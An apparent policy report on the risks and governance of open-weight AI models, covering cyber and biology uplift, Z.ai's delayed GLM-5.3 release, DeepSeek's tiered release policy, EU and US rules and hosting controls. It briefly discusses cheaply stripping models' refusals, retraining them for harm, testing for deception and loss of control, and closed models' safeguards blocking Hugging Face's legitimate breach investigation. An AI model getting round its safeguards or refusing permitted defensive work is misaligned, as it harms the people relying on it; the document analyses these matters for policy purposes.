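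Written tests have given more worrying results. In April 2025, SecureBio and other researchers published a test of practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A model that scores well on such a test can give useful advice, but a novice may still be unable to follow it with real equipment.

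Both results are mostly about closed models, but open ones have had time to catch up. OpenAI's modified gpt-oss was close to o3 in biology in August 2025, and CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is much newer than o3. The best open-weight models are probably now at least as capable as o3 in biology, but only a test like SecureBio's could confirm this.

A lack of public cases would not settle how dangerous these models are. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare, governments may keep them secret, and someone who asks a downloaded model for help leaves no record with a provider. Hacking is common enough for investigators to notice trends, but a single successful biological attack could cause more deaths than were avoided in all the earlier years without one, so governments have to rely more on experiments to judge the biological risk.

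A closed model would also be a poorer substitute for an open one in biology than in hacking. Developers of the leading closed models filter dangerous biology questions closely, and someone trying to make a pathogen may need help over many months, which gives the provider many chances to notice. Open weights would remove those chances. They may therefore add more risk in biology than in hacking, where attackers have many other tools, even though the public evidence of misuse is stronger for hacking.

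### What open models do for defenders

Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios reported that the company classes more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high-severity. Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

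Finding these flaws is a real benefit if someone fixes them, but Z.ai could have found them without publishing its weights. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected companies used Mythos Preview, which was never open, to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. A closed model can therefore serve defenders very well if its developer lets them use it.

Open weights are most useful for tasks that a model's developer would not help with. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because closed models' safeguards had blocked its investigation of a break-in. This is only one case, but it is better evidence that openness mattered than any of the attacks, because the company tried closed models first.

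South Korea's banks may be another example. Rules require them to keep their internal systems separate from outside networks, and the government is considering relaxing these rules so that banks can use AI for defence. A bank could instead run an open-weight model inside its own network, but it would need suitable chips and staff, and the regulator might still have to approve the model.

Defenders and attackers don't gain equally from every skill. A program's maintainers need to find as many of its flaws as possible, and GLM-5.3 is about as good at this as Mythos 5. It is weaker at building exploits, which attackers need more. This balance favours defenders, provided they fix the flaws they find. But the Firefox result mostly favours attackers, because the developers already had a fix and gained little from an exploit beyond learning which updates were most urgent.

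### The incident data that would settle the balance

Investigators know so much about the South Korean case because the attacker left folders of files open on the internet. Careful attackers don't do this, so public reports probably overrepresent careless ones. Closed providers also publish the misuse they detect, so counting the public cases for each kind of model would make open models look safer than they are.

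A more useful record would cover every serious attack that a national cybersecurity agency investigates, whether or not the attacker used AI. If the attacker used AI, investigators would record the model and version, and whether it ran on the attacker's own machines, with a hosting company or through the developer's service. They would also record which parts of the attack the model carried out, whether anyone had removed its safeguards, and whether the attacker had tried a closed model first.

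If attackers mostly reached open models through resellers and hosting companies, better monitoring of those companies would do more good than withholding weights. The case for withholding weights would be much stronger if many attackers had moved to local copies after a closed provider banned them. If attackers who used AI did no more damage than similar attackers without it, the choice of model would hardly matter.

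Researchers could also look for changes after a major release. Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3's weights made strong exploit-building widely available within a few weeks. If the release helped attackers, they should have started to exploit flaws sooner after fixes were published, especially in the kinds of software where GLM-5.3 does well. Closed models improved over the same months, so researchers would need to know which models the attackers used before attributing any change to GLM-5.3.

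Defenders would have to keep similar records. A list of flaws that a model found is less informative than the number that developers fixed before anyone exploited them. Companies that use open models to respond to an attack could report how much time the models saved and whether a closed provider had refused to help. With both sets of records, governments could compare the attacks that open weights made possible with the attacks that open weights helped to stop.

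## How developers now decide whether to release weights

Two Chinese developers changed how they release weights in the second half of 2026. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model, and DeepSeek published the conditions under which it will release or withhold weights. Both companies acted voluntarily and still assess their own models.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

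Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It first let selected security partners try the model in controlled settings, then opened wider access through its own service, and published the weights on 28 August. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wanted time to assess the model and strengthen its safeguards because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than expected, most of all in the later stages of an attack. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying weights.

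Z.ai still wanted to publish the weights because it thinks open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed providers. At launch, it also offered to audit selected open-source projects.

While GLM-5.3 ran only on Z.ai's servers, the company could screen risky requests and reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic treat such limits on their best hacking models as permanent. Z.ai's limits became much less effective on 28 August, when it released the weights. Axios reported that the company had acknowledged it could not control how people would modify or use them.

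The delay gave Z.ai time to find weaknesses in the model's refusals while it could still fix them for everyone, and it let Z.ai's partners use the model to look for flaws in their own software. But in Commey's baseline, where defenders need about five months on average, they would finish within the two-week delay only about 9% of the time.

Outsiders can't compare GLM-5.3's safeguards before and after those two weeks, so it is hard to know what Z.ai achieved. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, concluded that Z.ai had released the model without "meaningful safeguards". Their tests suggest that the extra work did little to stop deliberate misuse. Z.ai also announced the approximate release date before it had finished its assessments, so the delay looks more like time to prepare for a release than time to decide whether to go ahead with it.

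Z.ai added one lasting control through the licence. A company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass Z.ai's safety review before it uses GLM-5.3 commercially. The rule covers the largest cloud providers but not small hosting companies or resellers. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

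On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing what it calls systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

DeepSeek assesses a model separately for its own service and for open release because it has less control over a model once the weights are public (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). A model may therefore pass one assessment and fail the other.

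In each of the four areas, DeepSeek sorts the model into one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. The table combines the accounts in 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
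| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | DeepSeek analyses how close the model comes to a red line, applies its safeguards strictly, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red line, and the committee approves |

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company looks at residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. If DeepSeek finds it too high, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

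For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release. This favours measures such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data over filters on a server.

### Testing the bare weights

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek must test every candidate for open release without service-level safeguards, because downstream users could run it that way. In November, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model behaved unsafely more often without such safeguards than with them, which is a good reason to test this way.

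DeepSeek's tests cover both what the model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it is able to deceive people and whether it actually does. This distinction is useful for a hosted model, but a user who downloads the weights can train away a harmless tendency. To assess misuse risk, DeepSeek therefore needs to know what the model could do after an attacker retrained it, which OpenAI tried to find out for gpt-oss. Testing the model with the server's filters turned off shows only part of this.

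### An average model that leads in hacking

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model whose dangerous abilities score as follows on tests from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 60 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 45 | 55 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 56 | 55 | 70 | L2 |
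| Loss of control | 33 | 50 | 75 | L1 |
| Average | 54 | 55 | 75 | – |

DeepSeek classifies each area separately, so the model's hacking score puts it in L3 for hacking, even though its average score would put it in L1. If the model were L1, DeepSeek could publish the weights after an ordinary assessment. DeepSeek could still offer the L3 model as a service and filter hacking requests, if the model passed the same assessment. To publish the weights, the company would have to document a safety margin in hacking or train a version that was worse at it.

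This is a sensible way to treat specialised models, as GLM-5.3 shows. At its launch, Z.ai's model was a few points behind the best closed models overall, but it was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding software flaws and well behind it at exploiting them. Under DeepSeek's tiers, GLM-5.3 would be L3 if the evaluators went by its ability to find flaws and L2 if they went by its ability to exploit them. DeepSeek's evaluators would have to make the same choice for their own models, and the stricter choice is to base the tier on the most dangerous skill.

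### Why the bar rises

Because the tiers depend on other companies' models, a model can move to a lower tier without becoming safer. If closed developers raised the frontier in hacking from 80 to 90, the invented model, with its score of 82, would fall to L2. If another company then published weights that scored 85, the invented model would fall to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval.

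The case for this approach rests on marginal risk. If attackers can already download a model that scores 85, withholding one that scores 82 protects very few people. But the approach also makes DeepSeek's standard depend on its least careful competitor. Two developers with the same policy could even lead each other to accept more risk, since each release makes the next one easier to approve.

DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. Its evaluators must record both the risk a release adds by itself and how much it adds to the total risk from many releases. An L1 model must also pass a safety assessment, but only models at L2 and above need the full comparison with DeepSeek's red lines. Requiring that comparison for every model that could do serious harm, whatever competitors had released, would close most of the gap.

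DeepSeek may also find it hard to establish where the frontier is. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, so DeepSeek may have to rely on published scores for some of the strongest models. If it left out models it couldn't use, it would err on the side of caution, because the frontier would appear lower and more of its own models would count as L3. For now, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by months in most areas, so DeepSeek will probably apply the L2 conditions much more often than the L3 ones.

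### Judgement instead of fixed limits

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits for its red lines, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek reasons that risk depends on a model's abilities and tendencies, the resources it can use and where people deploy it, and that no single test score measures all of these. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, so a limit of 80% on today's hacking test might mean little in a year.

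The disadvantage is that nobody can predict what DeepSeek will refuse to release. Two experts could disagree about whether the same results show a large enough safety margin, and the company would have an interest in siding with the more optimistic one.

At DeepSeek, an ethics committee of at least seven people makes the final decision on L2 and L3 weights. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and DeepSeek can invite outside experts. Several of these teams benefit when a model comes out on time. DeepSeek keeps the staff who evaluate models separate from those who manage releases, which should make it harder to pressure the evaluators. As 刘 notes, it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

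With each model, DeepSeek will publish its reasons for the release and a summary of the test results, including any from outside tests. It has not promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model could help attackers might itself help them. But without the full analysis, outsiders can't check the margin. DeepSeek could avoid most of the danger by showing the analysis to a few independent experts and publishing their verdict. It has already taken a step towards this by commissioning Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro, which 程 also describes.

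### A framework for all open-weight developers

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed a more general approach, set out by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for harm. The developer can publish the weights.
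- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards. The developer releases the model in stages, gives access to vetted users, or offers it as a service while it considers publishing the weights.
- **Red:** the model crosses a red line. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

Tse and colleagues want developers to treat open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because a closed provider can exclude suspicious users, while an open release reaches everybody at once. They add that removing a model's safeguards may take a skilled team, but that team can republish the altered model for people without those skills. Developers should therefore, they argue, judge a model by what a well-resourced group could make it do.

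This is a stricter starting point than DeepSeek's L1, because a model could be weaker than the strongest open-weight model and still be too dangerous for the green zone. Tse and colleagues also compare models with existing ones. They would accept lighter checks for models well below the frontier, but they want developers to review regularly whether many small increases in risk have added up.

The risk that a society can accept depends partly on its defences, such as secure software and screening of DNA orders. They therefore also allow the limit on acceptable risk to rise as those defences improve, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today may be safe enough later. This is a better reason to relax the requirements than the one in DeepSeek's tiers, where they can fall simply because a competitor released a more dangerous model.

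The framework would also require developers to retest a model after any major change, including a change in post-training. GLM-5.3 supports this rule, because later training alone more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on a test of exploit building.

DeepSeek is more cautious about loss of control than Tse and colleagues are, and tests for it in every model. Tse and colleagues leave it out of the risks they analyse because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but they promise to add it if such evidence appears.

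The framework is only advice, and one of its two sponsors has an interest in how people see its releases. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access, but the staging lasted two weeks. Their green-zone standard would require Z.ai to justify publishing the weights by showing that even a version retrained for hacking posed an acceptable risk.

### Mistral, Moonshot and Alibaba

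Mistral and Z.ai (then known as Zhipu) both signed the 2024 AI Seoul Summit commitments, promising to set risk thresholds and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Mistral also has duties under EU law, but its release of Large 4 was less cautious than Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai did its extra safety work before publishing the weights, while Mistral promised stronger safeguards for later.

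Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service in July and published the weights about ten days later. It did not publicly justify this delay on safety grounds, if Wagner is right that Z.ai's delay in August was the first that a Chinese developer justified that way. A delay can also serve commercial purposes, since the developer is the only seller until the weights come out.

Alibaba was more restrictive than the other developers, keeping Qwen4-Max closed and publishing only a small model from the same family. This limits misuse much more than a two-week delay does, whatever Alibaba's motive. But a company that withholds weights to protect its sales can publish them as soon as that becomes more profitable, whereas outsiders can at least hold DeepSeek to its policy.

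Moonshot's decisions also affect DeepSeek's. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most capable open-weight model overall, and it sets the boundary between L1 and L2 in each risk area where it leads. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model next year, DeepSeek will be able to release more of its own models without the committee's approval.

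## What governments can still control

DeepSeek's policy binds only DeepSeek, while governments can set rules for many companies. But governments can't delete files that people have already downloaded. They can act at five points: the chips a developer trains on, its access to stronger teacher models, the release of the weights, the companies that host or buy the model, and what people do with it. Limits on chips and teacher models mostly affect future models. Only rules on use apply to someone who already has a private copy.

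### Training compute

The United States already required a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have also needed a licence to provide chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies remote access to a lot of computing power, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, decides applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

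The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For Nvidia's H100, that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

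DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s, so its cluster would have been 2.7 times the threshold. With about 760 chips, roughly the threshold, the same training would have taken about five months instead of under two. V4 Pro would have taken about 14 months on that many chips at the same speed per chip. The rule therefore still allows a company that is willing to wait to train a model like V3 without a licence, but it makes competing at the frontier much harder.

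The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, so a company can't avoid it by spreading one training run across connected sites. Reinforcement learning may be harder to restrict, because much of the work consists of copies of a model generating answers independently, which could happen at unlinked sites.

Enforcement depends on suppliers knowing who their customers are. In May 2026 the bureau had to clarify that its existing licence rules also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, after reports that some might have obtained Nvidia chips without licences in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). The new rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan,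 2026).

The rule already seems to be affecting the market. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. But Washington has made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some chips directly. Since January 2026 it has reviewed exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. If officials approve many of those sales, Chinese developers will have less need to rent chips abroad. They can also train on Chinese chips, as Z.ai has begun to do.

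None of these measures removes anyone's access to a published model. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for running Kimi K3, which would be only about a twelfth of the threshold if they were H100s.

### Access to teacher models

American companies control who can use Claude or GPT, and the government can punish those who evade the restrictions. In July 2026, after the White House accused Moonshot of distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The Entity List names foreign companies that Americans can't supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. By mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

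Z.ai's experience suggests that a listing would do little to stop releases. The company has been on the list since January 2025 and has published its whole GLM-5 series in that time. A listing restricts what Americans can send to a company but still lets them download what it publishes, which is why Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 in its defence in July.

The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, a bill in Congress, also targets this kind of copying, and the House committees want to "impose costs on illicit extraction". Penalties could hurt companies with foreign customers, investors or suppliers. But they wouldn't remove what a student model has already learned, and anyone could still train other models on a published student's outputs without using the American teacher model.

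The value of this control also depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' performance. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that Kimi K3's performance could not be "explained away by distillation". His view is more persuasive because OpenAI has an interest in blaming distillation. Blocking access to teacher models would probably slow Chinese developers in some skills without stopping them.

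### Europe's rules on release

The EU AI Act treats a free download as one way of placing a model on the European market. Its duties therefore apply to a Chinese company that posts weights for the whole world. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
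- publish a summary of the training data.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and its developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add that a licence doesn't qualify if it requires separate commercial agreements for particular uses or for large users. DeepSeek's MIT licence should qualify. The licences for Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 probably don't, because they require some companies to get the developer's agreement or pass its review first.

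The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act's preamble says that these duties may be harder to fulfil once the weights are released, and early notice gives the Commission a chance to act before then.

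Efficient training makes this threshold less effective. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model far weaker than today's best, took almost four times the threshold amount of computation. By the estimates given earlier, pretraining took a third of the threshold amount for DeepSeek V3 and about 97% for V4 Pro.

The Act also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so V4 Pro probably exceeds the threshold. If DeepSeek used a tenth as much compute for later training as for pretraining, as it did for V3.2, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

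CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but pretraining its base model took only about 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Later training would have to add almost half as much again before the law presumed a systemic risk. The presumption may therefore apply to V4 Pro but not to GLM-5.3, even though GLM-5.3 is better at hacking.

This mismatch grows as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take about 4.4 × 10^24 in 2026. It would be just as dangerous but well below the threshold. Distillation increases the mismatch because a student model can gain abilities with much less computation than its teacher needed.

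Lowering the compute threshold would catch more dangerous models, but also many harmless ones. The Act offers a better remedy by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on its abilities, size and number of users. A panel of scientific experts can also alert the Commission to such a model. Compute is still useful as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

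These duties mostly don't apply to fine-tuned copies. The guidelines suggest treating someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee put the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars.

### Europe's code of practice and enforcement

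Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first signatories included Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the Commission's list that August. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way.

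The code's security commitment gets weaker as open models improve, because it doesn't apply to any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. Guarding a weaker model does little good if thieves can download a better one, but the exemption means one developer's release can lower the standard for everyone else.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model.

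A recall of an open-weight model could make the developer and websites within reach of EU law take down the files, but it couldn't remove copies from private computers. The Commission also has far more leverage over Mistral, which is based in Paris, than over a Chinese start-up with no European offices or paying customers.

### Release rules in the United States and China

The United States has had an export control on model weights, but it never applied to open ones. In January 2025, as part of a broader rule, the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The government never enforced the broader rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it, including the control on weights. California's SB 53, a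 2025 law requiring developers of the largest models to publish their safety practices, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, about ten times the computation needed to train V4 Pro.

Restrictions on closed models can defeat their own purpose when users can switch to open ones. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 45 days later, and by most estimates K3 was less than six months behind. Foreign companies that had lost access to Fable could then use K3, which American officials could not shut off.

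Such a restriction makes more sense for a capability that only closed models have. Even K3 was weaker at hacking than the best American models, so keeping Mythos 5 from potential attackers could still give defenders more time. The government would need to review the restriction whenever a strong open model came out and exempt foreign defenders where it could.

China has more direct power over open releases than any other country because most of the leading developers are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. New open-source exports of listed technologies would go through simplified licensing. Until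 a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but it doesn't cover giving foreigners access to one through a website, app or API. It therefore gives Chinese developers a reason to keep their best models on their own servers. That would make misuse easier to monitor, but it would also send foreign users' data to Chinese companies and make those users more dependent on them.

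The ministry says most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the proposal is to prevent misuse. How strict the controls are will depend on the final list and how easily officials grant licences. Chinese developers continued to publish weights after the proposal, including Kimi K3.1 Pro's in November.

China's domestic rules do less to control the release of weights. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exclude research and development that doesn't serve the Chinese public. A company could therefore fall outside them if it only published weights for foreigners to download, but companies that publish weights usually run a chatbot in China too.

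### Hosting and procurement

Governments can most easily control what they buy. On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order, dated 24 July, requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems. It also covers products other companies have developed using DeepSeek's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

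Because the order names one company, an agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen or GLM. Two proposals in Congress would go further. The China FIREWALL Act would ban federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern" and of software that relies on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, according to Zhou. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, merging or distillation.

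Covering derivatives makes sense, because CrowdStrike found that a Llama model trained on R1's answers shared R1's political biases. But the wording could also cover American products. Anysphere built its Cursor model on Kimi K2.5, and Nvidia has relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train Nemotron. Whether Nemotron is "substantially" derived from DeepSeek's models would depend on how officials define the word, and they might have no reliable way to check without Nvidia's training records.

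The House committees' report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists five:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for tracing where models come from
- create an AI bill of materials, to show which models a product contains
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
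- evaluate Chinese models systematically.

The first and last would not restrict users. The proposed bar is much narrower than a general ban, so Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer its guests.

Procurement rules can protect an agency from insecure code, hijacked agents or dependence on a foreign supplier, and for those risks lawful users are the right people to regulate. But the rules bind only people who obey the law, so they would not have stopped the attacker who broke into South Korean banks.

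The objection is much stronger against a general ban. Law-abiding companies would lose cheap models, while criminals could keep using copies they already had or download new ones from foreign sites. Hugging Face would have lost the model that let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in in hours instead of the usual days. Uren argues against a ban for this reason and because the models are cheap and companies can run them on their own hardware.

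Some of the pressure for a ban comes from competitors. According to Uren, a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

Restrictions on Chinese models would be less disruptive if companies could switch to comparable American open models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But in November the best-scoring American open model on the Artificial Analysis index, Inkling 2 Small, scored 15 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company forced to switch at that time would have had to accept a weaker model or pay for a closed one.

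Hosting companies may be the best remaining point of control over large models, but governments have done less about them. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so most of its users need to rent access or machines. A law could require companies that sell access to the most capable models to verify customers, look for signs of attacks and close abusive accounts. Unlike the safety review in Z.ai's licence, it could also cover the small resellers that attackers may prefer.

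Such a law would work less well against someone who rents bare machines and runs the model on them, because the company renting them out might see only encrypted traffic. It would become less effective as smaller models improved. It would also need a way to approve defenders in advance, so that hosts didn't block them the way closed providers blocked Hugging Face.

### Use

Governments can still ban harmful uses of open-weight models. Breaking into a bank is a crime whatever software the attacker uses. Similarly, the EU AI Act bans practices such as social scoring, in which an authority or company treats people unfairly because of a general rating of their behaviour, and the ban has no exception for open-source systems.

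These laws apply to every copy of a model, including altered ones, but they are usually enforced only after harm has occurred. The threat of punishment may deter a bank from using a prohibited system, but it does little to deter a hacker who expects not to be caught. After a biological attack, punishment would come far too late.

Governments can also make misuse harder without knowing which model an attacker has. Screening DNA orders and speeding up software updates protect people against misuse of open and closed models alike. These measures cost money and can take years, but they keep working after the weights are public.

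### Where one country is not enough

Some controls work when a single government adopts them, while others fail if an important country stays out.

| Control | Who can act alone | Whose help is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | The US, while leading chips depend on American technology | Countries with large data centres |
| Access to teacher models | The US, for American models | Developers of strong models elsewhere |
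| Release of weights | Each government, for its own developers | Every country with a leading open-weight developer |
| Hosting | Each government, for companies on its territory | Countries where hosts and resellers could move |
| Government purchasing | Any government | None |
| Criminal use | Each government, for offenders within reach | Police in the offender's country |

The United States is using threats to seek cooperation on chips. In the November rule, it warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions and tighter limits on the chips they can buy. This may work on Malaysia, which wants more American chips, but it gives Washington no influence over what Chinese factories produce.

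Limits on release need international agreement more than any other control does. If the United States and Europe stopped their developers from publishing dangerous weights, anyone could still download a Chinese model, and a strict Chinese rule wouldn't stop American and European developers from publishing theirs. A workable agreement would have to include at least China, the United States and the EU. It would also have to base the limit on tests of dangerous abilities, since a compute threshold could miss a model like GLM-5.3. American and Chinese officials couldn't agree on concrete commitments even about distillation at their talks in Chengdu in July.

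Other countries could easily detect a breach of such an agreement because the weights would be public, but by then people would already have copies. The agreement would therefore have to include testing before release, and each government would have to either trust the other governments' testers or let foreign testers examine its own companies' unreleased models.
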